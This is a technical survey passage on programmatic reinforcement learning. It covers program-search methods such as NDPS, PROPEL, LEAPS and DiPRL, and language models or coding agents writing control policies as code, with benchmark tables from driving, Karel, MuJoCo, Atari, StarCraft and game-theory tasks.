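The search method of Verma and colleagues, neurally directed program search (NDPS), uses a neural policy as its teacher. It works with templates, which are programs whose constants are still blank:

1. The teacher drives a lap. NDPS records the sensor histories and the teacher's actions.
2. NDPS lists templates that the sketch allows, shorter ones first, and chooses constants that make each template imitate the teacher. It then drives with the best imitators and starts from the one with the highest reward.
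3. The current program drives a lap. NDPS adds the situations it met to the data, labelled with the action the teacher would have taken.
4. NDPS lists templates with a structure similar to the current program's, fits their constants, and moves to the program whose actions are closest to the teacher's over all the data.
5. It measures the new program's reward and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

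NDPS fits the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradient. This method builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants, based on the settings tried so far, and uses it to pick the next setting.

The teacher makes the search easier because the distance from the teacher gives a separate error for every recorded situation. The reward for a lap sums up many decisions, so it gives little information about which constant to change. Step 3 uses the same remedy as DAgger, since a program that drifts toward a wall gets into situations the teacher never reaches, and the search needs the teacher's actions there too.

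Removing one part at a time shows how much each contributes. These are average lap times in minutes and seconds, and a dash means that the search found no program able to finish the race within 12 hours:

| | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-then choices | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS without a teacher | 2:07.09 | – |
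| NDPS without step 3 | – | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | – | – |

Without the sketch, the language still contains every program that NDPS found, but the search fails to find them among the others, so a wider language isn't automatically better. The if-then choices hardly matter on the easier track, where a single PID controller is almost as fast.

On Aalborg, the program takes 45% longer per lap than its teacher. The teacher was trained without regard to what a PID program can express, so NDPS may be fitting programs to manoeuvres that no program in the sketch can reproduce.

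### Keeping the teacher within reach

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher and the program improve together. In their method, PROPEL, the teacher is the current program π plus a small correction by a neural network *f*:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

where λ is a small positive number. Each round has two steps:

1. **Update.** PROPEL holds the program fixed and trains the network with a policy-gradient method. With *J* for the expected cost and η for the step size, each gradient step is

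$$f \leftarrow f - \eta\lambda\,\nabla_f J(\pi + \lambda f)$$

2. **Project.** The mixed policy *h* becomes the teacher, and a DAgger-style search finds a program that imitates it. This program is the π of the next round.

Suppose the program steers by 0.20 in some situation, λ is 0.1 and the network's output is 0.5. The mixed policy steers by 0.25, so the next program only has to increase its steering by 0.05. An independently trained teacher might steer by 0.90 in the same situation, and perhaps no program in the language could match that.

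This is a form of projected gradient descent, which takes a step in a large space and then returns to the nearest permitted point. Verma and colleagues prove that after *T* rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi_t)\Big] - J(\pi^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon}\;+\;\beta\Big)$$

Here π* is the best program in the language, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, β bounds their bias, and ε bounds the projection error. The errors do not accumulate from round to round. But if ε is 0.01, the first term cannot fall below 0.1σ, however long the search runs. With noisy gradient estimates, a poor program search therefore limits the guarantee even if the estimates are unbiased.

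The proof assumes that the cost is convex, so the cost of averaging two policies is never higher than the average of their costs. This assumption can fail in driving. With an obstacle ahead, swerving left and swerving right may both be safe, while averaging the two steers the car into the obstacle. The guarantee also compares PROPEL only with the best program in the language, which may perform poorly.

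In the experiments, NDPS started from a slow, hand-written PID controller. The neural policy, trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions, also served as the teacher for NDPS. The table gives the median best lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Track | Starting program | Neural policy | NDPS | PROPEL |
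|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) |

PROPEL beat NDPS on every track, partly because of its alternating steps and partly because it started from a hand-written program that never crashed. NDPS crashed exactly as often as the neural policy it copied. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from neural policies instead, it too failed on several tracks.

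PROPEL also works with regression trees in place of PID programs. The trees were faster on all five tracks, though they crashed more often on the last three.

### Programs that repeat a manoeuvre

To leave a tight parking space, a driver goes forward and back as often as the gap requires. Halfway between the two neighbouring cars, the right action depends on which manoeuvre is under way, and a policy without memory has no record of that. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, therefore write policies as state machines. A state machine is always in one of a few modes. Each mode has its own simple action rule, and conditions on the observations determine when to change mode. For the parking task, their method found this policy:

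| Mode | Action | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward and to the left | Mode 2 when the car in front is within 0.31; mode 3 when the way out is clear |
| 2 | Backward and to the right | Mode 1 when the car behind is within 0.33 |
| 3 | Forward and to the right | Stop when parallel to the lane |

The policy alternates between modes 1 and 2 as many times as necessary. It is meant to work even in tighter spaces than those in training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) examines parking along with the racing and Karel tasks.

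Gradient methods tend to get stuck on state machines, which have few parameters and abrupt mode changes. Inala and colleagues again use a teacher, in this case a set of plans, one for each starting position. Each plan is a fixed sequence of stages with no loops or conditions, such as driving forward-left for some time and then backward-right for some time. Given a model of how the car moves, numerical optimisation can find such plans fairly easily.

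Plans made independently would be hard to merge. One might reverse sharply, another gently, and a third might use a detour that suits only its own starting position. The teacher therefore chooses each plan τ, for starting position *x*₀, to maximise

$$\lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau \mid \pi, x_0)$$

*R* is the reward, λ is its weight, and *p* is the probability that the current state machine π would produce the plan. The second term favours plans built from manoeuvres that the state machine already uses. The student then assigns the stages of all the plans to modes and fits each mode's action and switching conditions, and the teacher plans again.

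The paper gives an example with two starting positions over two rounds. The teacher's plans had a perfect reward of 0 in both rounds, while the state machine's rewards rose from −0.30 and −0.36 to −0.15 and −0.04. The improvement therefore came from making the plans easier to express as one machine.

The method needs a model of the system's motion, and it suits only state machines with few modes. Inala and colleagues solved all their test problems with at most four modes. They warn that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, and that the data needed to identify the right structure may too. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) puts more behaviour into each mode by replacing the simple action rule with a readable program.

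### Searching a latent space of programs

Karel is a small language designed for teaching beginners to program. A robot moves on a grid with walls, picks up markers and puts them down. It has five actions and five yes-or-no tests, such as whether the square ahead is clear. The language has if-statements and two kinds of loop. In one task, TopOff, the robot earns reward for adding a marker wherever one already lies, and a program along these lines does most of the work:

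```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
```

If an edit replaces `frontIsClear` with `markersPresent`, the robot stops at the first empty square. Random sampling is also unlikely to find the program. Researchers generate random Karel programs by choosing each grammar rule with a fixed probability, such as 0.15 for a while-loop and 0.08 for an if-statement. The chance of generating this program is the product of the probabilities of all its rules, about one in two million.

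Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tried to make the search smoother. Their system, LEAPS, first learns a latent space, in which a list of numbers (a vector) stands for each program, and then searches among the vectors:

1. Generate 50,000 random programs without reference to any task, and use 35,000 of them for training.
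2. Train one network to turn a program into a vector and another to turn the vector back into a program.
3. For a given task, draw a batch of vectors, turn them into programs and run them.
4. Average the vectors of the best programs, draw the next batch around that average, and repeat.

Three training losses shape the space in step 2. The first penalises differences between the text of the rebuilt program and the original, and the second penalises differences in their behaviour. The third penalises errors made by another network that predicts the program's actions from the vector. The second and third are meant to bring programs that behave alike, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move", close together even though their texts differ.

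LEAPS got a perfect score of 1 on StairClimber, which requires repeating a four-step routine up a staircase. A VIPER tree scored 0.02, and a neural policy with the same five tests as input scored 0.13. On Harvester, where the robot has to collect a marker from every square, LEAPS scored only 0.45. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a solution by hand and found it longer and more complex than most of the random training programs, which probably explains why LEAPS did not find it.

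### Searching the program text directly

A search over vectors still has to turn each vector into a program and run it, so the latent space provides no gradient of the return. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, asked whether it helps at all. They compared LEAPS with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods:

1. Generate a random program from the grammar.
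2. Make 250 variants. For each, delete a randomly chosen part of the program and grow a random replacement from the grammar.
3. Run the variants. If one earns more than the current program, move to it and return to step 2.
4. If none does, start again from a new random program, up to a total of one million program evaluations.

They also tried a different search in a latent space. This beam search keeps the 16 best candidates and explores around each of them, where LEAPS explores around an average. The mean returns, with a maximum of 1, were:

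| Task | LEAPS | Beam search in latent space | Hill climbing on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey (Karel version) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

On the first four tasks, beam search did as well as hill climbing, so much of LEAPS's shortfall there probably came from its search method rather than its latent space. The results on DoorKey and Snake are stronger evidence against the latent space, as is a controlled experiment in which Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing over both program text and the latent space from 10,000 starting points per task. Searches over text were always at least as likely to reach a given return as searches in the latent space, and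 often much more likely. Small edits to the text also preserved behaviour about as well as small steps in the latent space, even though LEAPS had trained its space to have that property.

The return in DoorKey, for example, has a plateau at 0.5. The robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal there. A program that picks up the marker and then turns toward the door earns no more than one that picks it up and stops. The searches in the latent space never got past 0.5, although that space contained better programs. Hill climbing rarely got past 0.5 from any one starting point, but with enough restarts it did so often enough to average 0.84.

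In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to reduce the number of programs that must be run. It was trained on the 50,000 LEAPS programs and writes a program one grammar rule at a time. It matched or beat LEAPS on five of six tasks after trying 28 to 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS. It still does not solve the harder tasks, and its score of 0.23 on CleanHouse is far below hill climbing's.

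### Training a soft program on reward

*DiPRL* points out that hill climbing wastes information by keeping a program's return and discarding the record of what happened at each step. Hill climbing also needs a separate procedure for real-valued constants. Karel has no such constants, but a controller for a robot or a car may have dozens.

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, train the program by policy gradient, without a neural policy to imitate. They soften each if-statement as in a soft tree, so that both branches contribute. Their new idea is to soften the program's structure too. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as ending with a controller or adding another if-statement, the soft program includes both options, with weights that sum to 1. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 times the controller's output plus 0.3 times the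 if-statement's output. Training alternates between updating the constants and updating these structural weights. After this training, Qiu and Zhu keep only the option with the largest weight at each choice and retrain the constants.

One of their programs guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze with three possible goals. It has three branches, the first of which combines 95% of a skill for walking up with 5% of a skill for walking left. A reader can see which direction each branch favours, but the conditions are harder to interpret because each is a weighted sum of six inputs. The program also doesn't show how the robot walks, because the walking skills are neural networks that the researchers trained beforehand.

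The risk comes when training discards the options with smaller weights, since they may have contributed to the return. Retraining cannot always repair the damage, because the remaining program may have too few branches. *DiPRL* (short for "differentiable discrete programmatic reinforcement learning") addresses this by pushing the soft program toward a single structure during training. In its language, a program is a chain of if-else tests, so the depth determines the structure. If *p*_d is the weight on depth *d*, the uncertainty about the structure is the entropy

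$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

*H* is 0.69 when two depths have equal weight, 0.06 when one has 99% of the weight, and zero when only one remains. DiPRL maximises the return while penalising *H* above a small target. It adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically, because a penalty that is strong from the start forces a choice of structure before training has explored the useful branches, while a weak one leaves the behaviour spread over several structures.

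The method comes with a bound. If *H* is at most ε when training ends, keeping only the most probable structure changes the return by at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where Δ is the largest difference in value between the kept and the discarded parts. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is Δ itself, so the entropy has to become very small before the bound promises much. The bound also covers only the choice of structure. It does not cover the switch from soft conditions to hard ones.

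The experiments compared DiPRL with the method of Qiu and Zhu at each stage, averaging over three runs:

| Task | Qiu and Zhu: soft program | After cutting | After retraining | DiPRL | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (grid puzzle) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mountain car | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 | −98.6 |
| Running robot with hurdles | 250.4 | −848.8 | −443.8 | 723.9 | −780.4 |
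| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363.4 | −506.3 | −223.6 | 220.3 | −657.0 |

Cutting the soft program made both robot controllers' performance collapse, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. DiPRL avoided the collapse, but its maze program still earned less reward than the soft program. With only three runs, small differences are weak evidence. The running robot's scores after retraining, for example, had a standard deviation of 916.

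VIPER did better than DiPRL on mountain car (−97.1) and acrobot, and much worse on lunar lander, where it scored 164.3 and DiPRL 260.2. The comparison is not between equally readable policies, because VIPER's tests use one input each and DiPRL's use a weighted sum of all of them. DiPRL's cart-pole program has a single test:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
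    push left
else:
    push right
```

The program scores a perfect 500. It gives the pole's angle the largest weight and, like the simpler policies for this task, pushes right when the pole leans far enough to the right.

### Programs for scheduling a workshop

*Scheduling That Speaks* applies program search to job-shop scheduling. Each job is a list of operations in a fixed order. Each operation needs a particular machine, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as starting the shortest operation first.

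The DSL takes five of these rules as its actions and five summary measures as its inputs. One program reads:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    use the shortest operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how evenly machine load, remaining job time and the shortest remaining operation times are spread.

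The search, called ProRL, has two levels. The outer level changes the program's structure at random, much as hill climbing does in Karel. For each new structure, the inner level fits the constants by Bayesian optimisation, using the finishing time as the score. ProRL then continues from the best program. It uses no teacher, whereas NDPS without one found no program that could finish a race on Aalborg. One likely reason ProRL can work without a teacher is that every action here is already a sensible rule. Even a random program therefore produces a complete schedule, while a random driving program may crash at the first bend.

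The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, for one set of standard test problems:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Standard solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

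On average, ProRL took about 50 seconds for 100 episodes and about 22 minutes for 10,000, while the network, trained with PPO, needed 77 minutes. The only reward comes when the last job finishes, so PPO has to estimate how much each earlier choice contributed, while ProRL only compares finishing times.

The solver does far better on small problems, so the program would be worth using there only if its readability made up for its worse results. On the largest problems, the program does better than the solver and takes less time. However, ProRL ran a separate search for each problem, so the experiments show that it can quickly find a good program for a known set of jobs, but not that one program would keep working as new orders arrive.

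### Finding out why a search failed

When a search returns a poor program, a useful check is to write one by hand in the same language, as Trivedi and colleagues did for their Karel tasks. If the hand-written program does well, the language can express a good policy and the search failed to find one, as with LEAPS on Harvester.

If nobody can write a good program in the language, the language probably lacks a construct that the task needs, and longer searches won't help. A task that requires counting needs a loop or memory. DiPRL has only if-else tests, so on such a task it may produce a program that is readable but far from the best. The actions can also be too limited. In ProRL, no program can make a scheduling decision that differs from those of all five dispatching rules. Adding a construct enlarges the search space, so it is best to add one at a time and check that the search still finds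 the programs it found before.

If the language is adequate and a teacher is available, the next step is to compare the program's actions with the teacher's. If they remain far apart at every program size that people can read, there is probably a representation gap. PROPEL is then a better choice than NDPS, and it can start from the hand-written program. Searching on reward alone also removes the gap, but it requires a simulator fast enough to run very many programs.

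A plateau appears in the search log as hundreds of variants with exactly the same return. More restarts may be enough to escape it, as they were for DoorKey. Otherwise, the designer can add a small reward for an intermediate step, such as reaching the door, and then score the finished program on the original reward to check that it doesn't stop after collecting the added one.

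## Having a language model write the policy as code

A random search over programs spends most of its time on programs that no programmer would write. A language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text and code, can propose something close to a sensible program straight away. In 2026, several groups built on this with much the same loop:

1. The researchers describe the observations, the actions and usually the reward, often in Python.
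2. The model writes a policy as a Python function that takes an observation and returns an action.
3. Ordinary software runs the function in the environment for one or more episodes.
4. The model receives its program back with the score and some account of what happened, and revises it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the software keeps the best program.

The language model works only in steps 2 and 4. The finished policy is plain code, which makes it fast. In the Atari tests in *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a program written by a language model took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, a PPO network took 76.5 microseconds, and a language model that chose every action itself took 1.29 seconds.

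Writing the policy in Python also avoids the limits of a DSL. The model has learned how people write controllers, so it doesn't need a sketch as NDPS did.

### Replacing the training algorithm with prompts

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) tests whether this loop can replace a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its method, PromptPO, gives a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) the reward function's source code and a description of the observations and actions, but no information about how actions change the state.

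In PromptPO, the language model first writes a function that summarises an episode, for example by the lowest and average values of quantities that affect the reward. It then writes ten candidate policies per round. PromptPO runs all ten, picks the one with the highest return and asks the model to assess it briefly in writing. The next prompt contains this assessment and the best policies from all earlier rounds. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

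The comparison covers 19 environments, with the best of several standard algorithms as the opponent in most of them:

| Environments | Final return of PromptPO | Fewer interactions than RL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random grid worlds | Equal on all 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Maze with a rolling ball | Equal | 1 of 1 |
| 4 robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | Higher on 1, equal on 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 simulators: insulin doses, pandemic rules, motorway traffic | Higher on 2, equal on 1 | 3 of 3 |
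| 6 MuJoCo tasks | Equal or higher on 2, lower on 4 | 1 of 6 |

PromptPO matched or beat the best algorithm in 15 environments and needed fewer interactions in 14, including 11 where it needed less than a tenth as many. Two of the 15 are grid worlds that count as ties because neither PromptPO nor the best algorithm solved them.

The grid worlds are new, so the model can't have seen them. The agent crosses a board of 10 by 10 squares, losing one point per step and earning 1,000 at the goal. Some squares hold it in place with a certain probability, some send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a loss of 1,000. The policy receives the board as numbers, and nobody tells the model what each number stands for. PromptPO found its best policies in the first round, probably because trying ten different guesses is already a good deal of exploration. On the two unsolved boards, the agent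 must visit two particular squares in order before it can earn the points at the goal. When the researchers described this requirement in the prompt for one of these boards, PromptPO wrote a nearly optimal policy.

The grid-world programs contain a planning algorithm, such as value iteration, and run it at every step. Value iteration recalculates the value of every square from its neighbours until the values settle. The policy is easy to describe, and a programmer recognises the algorithm at once, but nobody could work out the next action by hand. Each sweep over the 100-square board takes 400 calculations, one for each of the four moves from each square.

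Most of PromptPO's failures are in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the torque at each joint of a walking or swimming body. PromptPO does well in the robot-arm tasks, where the policy sets how far the hand should move. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that language models struggle with fine-grained continuous control. For both kinds of task, the model wrote proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the distance from a target, so the failures may also come from its narrow choice of program. The model also has to guess every constant from a few summary numbers.

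### Letting random search set the numbers

For such tasks, Code to Control (Ahmed and colleagues) has the language model write the structure of the controller and uses a numerical search to fit the constants. For Atari games, where the actions are simple button presses, the language model still writes the whole policy.

The Atari version uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and object-level input from OCAtari with positions, sizes and velocities. The model gets 20 episodes per run and revises its latest program after each one. In Pong, one revision made most of the difference:

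```
BEFORE   target = ball.y
         move toward the target if it is more than 8 pixels away

AFTER    target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
         move toward the target if it is more than 4 pixels away
```

When the ball is level with the paddle and moving down by 3 pixels per step, the first program keeps the paddle still. The second aims 15 pixels lower and starts moving the paddle at once. The model made the change after receiving a record of the paddle arriving late, and the score rose from −8 to +18. Finding the second program took seven calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play.

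VIPER's tree needed 63 tests for a similar score. The written program needs only two comparisons because it can add a multiple of the velocity to the position, which an axis-aligned tree cannot do. The code also shows that the program ignores bounces off the walls and follows the ball even when the ball is moving away.

On all six Atari games in the study, the written programs beat PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps. Against PPO trained for 20 million steps, they won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The programs used fewer than 60,000 steps on most games.

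These scores overstate typical performance because each is the median, over three runs, of the best single episode in each run. If twenty equally good programs had scores that varied with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best score would be about 187 points above their common average. In Pong, a jump of 26 points is too large to be luck alone, but a narrow win over PPO could be. Keeping the best program is still necessary, because revisions often do harm. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier episode of the same run, and the best program typically appeared around the fifth episode. All the programs ran without crashing, so the danger is that a revision makes the logic worse.

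For MuJoCo, Claude Opus 4.8 sees 40 recorded steps of random movement and writes 14 terms that might be useful. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, the terms include the height of the torso, the forward speed, the sum of the back-leg angles, the torso's tilt multiplied by its speed, and two waves that rise and fall with time. With φ for the list of terms at state *s* and step *t*, the torques are

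$$a = \text{clip}\big(W\,\hat{\phi}(s,t),\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}\big)$$

The hat means that the program rescales each term by its running average and spread, so that an equal change to any weight has a comparable effect. The clip keeps the torques within the permitted range. *W* is a table of weights, with six rows of 14 for HalfCheetah, and augmented random search fits them. This method changes all the weights in random directions, runs the controller and moves the weights toward the directions that gave more reward, without using gradients. The model writes six such lists of terms for each task, and the final policy is the best of the six fitted controllers.

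The results are median returns. In the table, "written simulator" is the better of two methods in which a language model writes a model of the environment and a planner uses it to choose actions. "True simulator" is a planner that can consult MuJoCo itself, and CQL is a neural method that learns from recorded data:

| Task | Code to Control | Written simulator | CQL | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
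| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 137 | 229 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | −1 | 893 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 278 | 335 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 28 | 318 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 393 | 1,861 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 998 | 1,305 |
| HumanoidStandup | 127,370 | 29,715 | 51,046 | 138,076 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 15 | 67 | 43 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,359 | 100 | 164 | 242 |
| Reacher | −9.2 | −7.0 | −11.5 | −6.8 |

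Code to Control beat the planner that uses the true simulator on six tasks, but that planner can be a weak baseline. It scores only 43 out of a possible 1,000 on the inverted pendulum. The table also omits PPO and the other algorithms that beat PromptPO on MuJoCo, so it doesn't show whether separating a policy's structure from its numerical parameters closes that gap. It also doesn't show how much the terms written by the language model contribute, because random search can fit linear policies to the raw observations too.

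Some controllers earned high returns while barely moving. Hopper and Walker2d give a reward for every step without a fall, and their controllers travelled only 1.5 and 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid ended slightly behind its starting point. HalfCheetah and Swimmer give no such reward, and their controllers travelled 213 and 13 metres.

Ahmed and colleagues used Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes, to test what happens when the physics changes. The model wrote three controllers for the normal game, and the researchers then changed the game in eight ways without querying the model again. All three controllers survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, gravity that increased midway, air drag and a narrower gap. Under the other four changes, a controller failed in five tests. Refitting only its constants restored full survival in three of these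 tests and helped in the other two. Refitting did not restore full survival under reversed gravity, because a bird that falls upward needs different rules as well as different constants.

### Giving a coding agent the simulator's source code

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and decide what to try next. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave one such agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment, so it could read exactly how actions change the state and what earns reward. The agent was allowed to test its policies in up to 1,600 episodes per task, but not to train a neural network. The finished policy receives only the observations that a neural policy would receive.

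The tasks included battles from *StarCraft II*, in which each soldier chooses its own actions from what it can see nearby. Stalkers shoot from a distance, and Zealots fight hand to hand. The agent also wrote policies for MiniGrid puzzles and for Box2D, a physics simulator with a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the source code withheld:

| Task | RL baseline | Agent without source code | Agent with source code |
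|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 6.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Corridor battle | 0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FourRooms | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving obstacles | 90.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory | 22.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lunar lander | 228.4 | 291.4 | 289.6 |
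| Lunar lander with wind | 148.4 | 280.8 | 277.6 |
| Bipedal walker | 208.8 | 236.0 | 295.6 |
| Bipedal walker, rough ground | −95.9 | −28.2 | −13.4 |

The percentages are win or success rates, and the other figures are returns. The baselines are QMIX (a method for teams of agents) in *StarCraft*, a deep Q-network in MiniGrid and PPO in Box2D. The agent's figures come from the same 100-episode trials that decided which policy to keep. Choosing policies this way slightly favours lucky ones, but far less than picking the best single episode does.

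Counting four further tasks about teamwork, the agent beat the baseline in 15 of 16 tasks both with and without source code. Source code raised the score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five, so most of the advantage over the baselines has another cause. Source code mattered most for the bipedal walker, where results without it also varied widely between runs. In FourRooms, the agent learned from the code that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so its policy could infer walls it had not yet seen and needed 28.4 moves on average instead of 34.4.

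Some of the baselines are weak. A deep Q-network never solved DoorKey, but DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of the environment, reached 80% success after 400,000 steps. DreamerV3 also beat the agent on both walker tasks. There is better evidence that the agent needs less experience, since it reached 80% on DoorKey after 1,789 steps. The saving is smaller when the policy has to control a gait. On the ordinary walker, the agent needed about 530,000 steps to match PPO's level, while PPO needed about 633,000.

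The *StarCraft* policies contain rules that a player would recognise. In the battle between mixed teams, each Stalker follows a rule of this form:

```
danger = distance to the nearest enemy Zealot
if danger < 2.8 or (steps_since_last_shot < 4 and danger < 5.7):
    retreat, mainly from the closest enemies
else:
    shoot a target in range
```

Players call this kiting. The Zealots rank the enemy Stalkers by distance, health and shields. Since they all use the same ranking, they tend to attack the same enemy without exchanging messages. Averaged over the four battles, 35% of the agent's soldiers died, compared with 84% under QMIX.

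Zhang and colleagues also had the agent write policies from recorded data alone, without running anything. They used D4RL, a standard collection of such recordings. Its scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Tasks | Agent | Best average of six learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
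| Robot arm in a kitchen | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| MuJoCo running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The learning methods had only the recordings, while the agent also had the source code. The code helped the agent a lot in the kitchen, where it scored 96.2 with the code and 40.9 without it on recordings with few complete successes. The code defines which position counts as "done" for each object, so the agent could tell what each recorded movement had achieved. The agent did worse than the learning methods on running, hopping and hand control, much as PromptPO did worse on torque control.

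A policy from this loop may contain no readable rules. For HalfCheetah, with 1% of the recordings, the agent fitted a kernel regression, which computes each action as a weighted blend of recorded examples. The resulting Python program scored 41.0, about as well as the demonstrations, but a reader learns little from it about how the body runs.

The agent can also revise a policy by reading its source code, without running anything. Its policy for moving obstacles succeeded in 15% of episodes on a smaller board with random starting positions, and one such revision raised this to 100%. In *StarCraft*, the same procedure turned the policy for 8 Marines against 9 into one that won 94% of battles of 10 against 11, but only 14% of 5 against 6 and none of 27 against 30.

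The bill for the model came to about $1 per MiniGrid task, $14 per Box2D task and $17 per *StarCraft* battle.

### Writing programs to beat other programs

In a game between agents, the best policy depends on the opponent. Policy-space response oracles, an established method, handle this by building up a set of policies. In each round, they compute a mixture σ of the present policies that none of them can beat, and then look for a new policy that does best against the mixture:

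$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}\big[u(\pi,\pi')\big]$$

where *u* is the payoff of π against π′. The new policy joins the set, and the next round begins. Normally, deep reinforcement learning finds the new policy. At Google DeepMind, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write it as code instead. Since the opponents are programs too, the prompt can contain their source code or a summary of it.

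They tried three ways of using the model: having it write each program in one attempt, having it revise a losing program up to ten times, and having it propose changes to programs in an evolutionary search. For the search, they used AlphaEvolve, which keeps several populations of programs, repeatedly has the model modify the better ones and scores the results. The cart-pole program in *BASIL* evolved through random changes, whereas here a language model proposes each change. FunSearch, an earlier system of this kind, has also produced a program for a maze with sparse rewards.

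The test games were rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, against 43 programs that people had written for competitions, and 100 hands of a tiny poker game with six cards, against three fixed opponents. "Worst loss" is the average loss to the most damaging opponent:

| Source of new policies | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
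| Model with revisions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

More search made the programs safer in both games. In rock-paper-scissors, it also lowered their average score, because the method optimises against strong opponents and not for exploiting weak ones. When the prompts contained the source code of the five most important opponents instead of summaries, revision raised the average score to 159.8, with a worst loss of 37.7.

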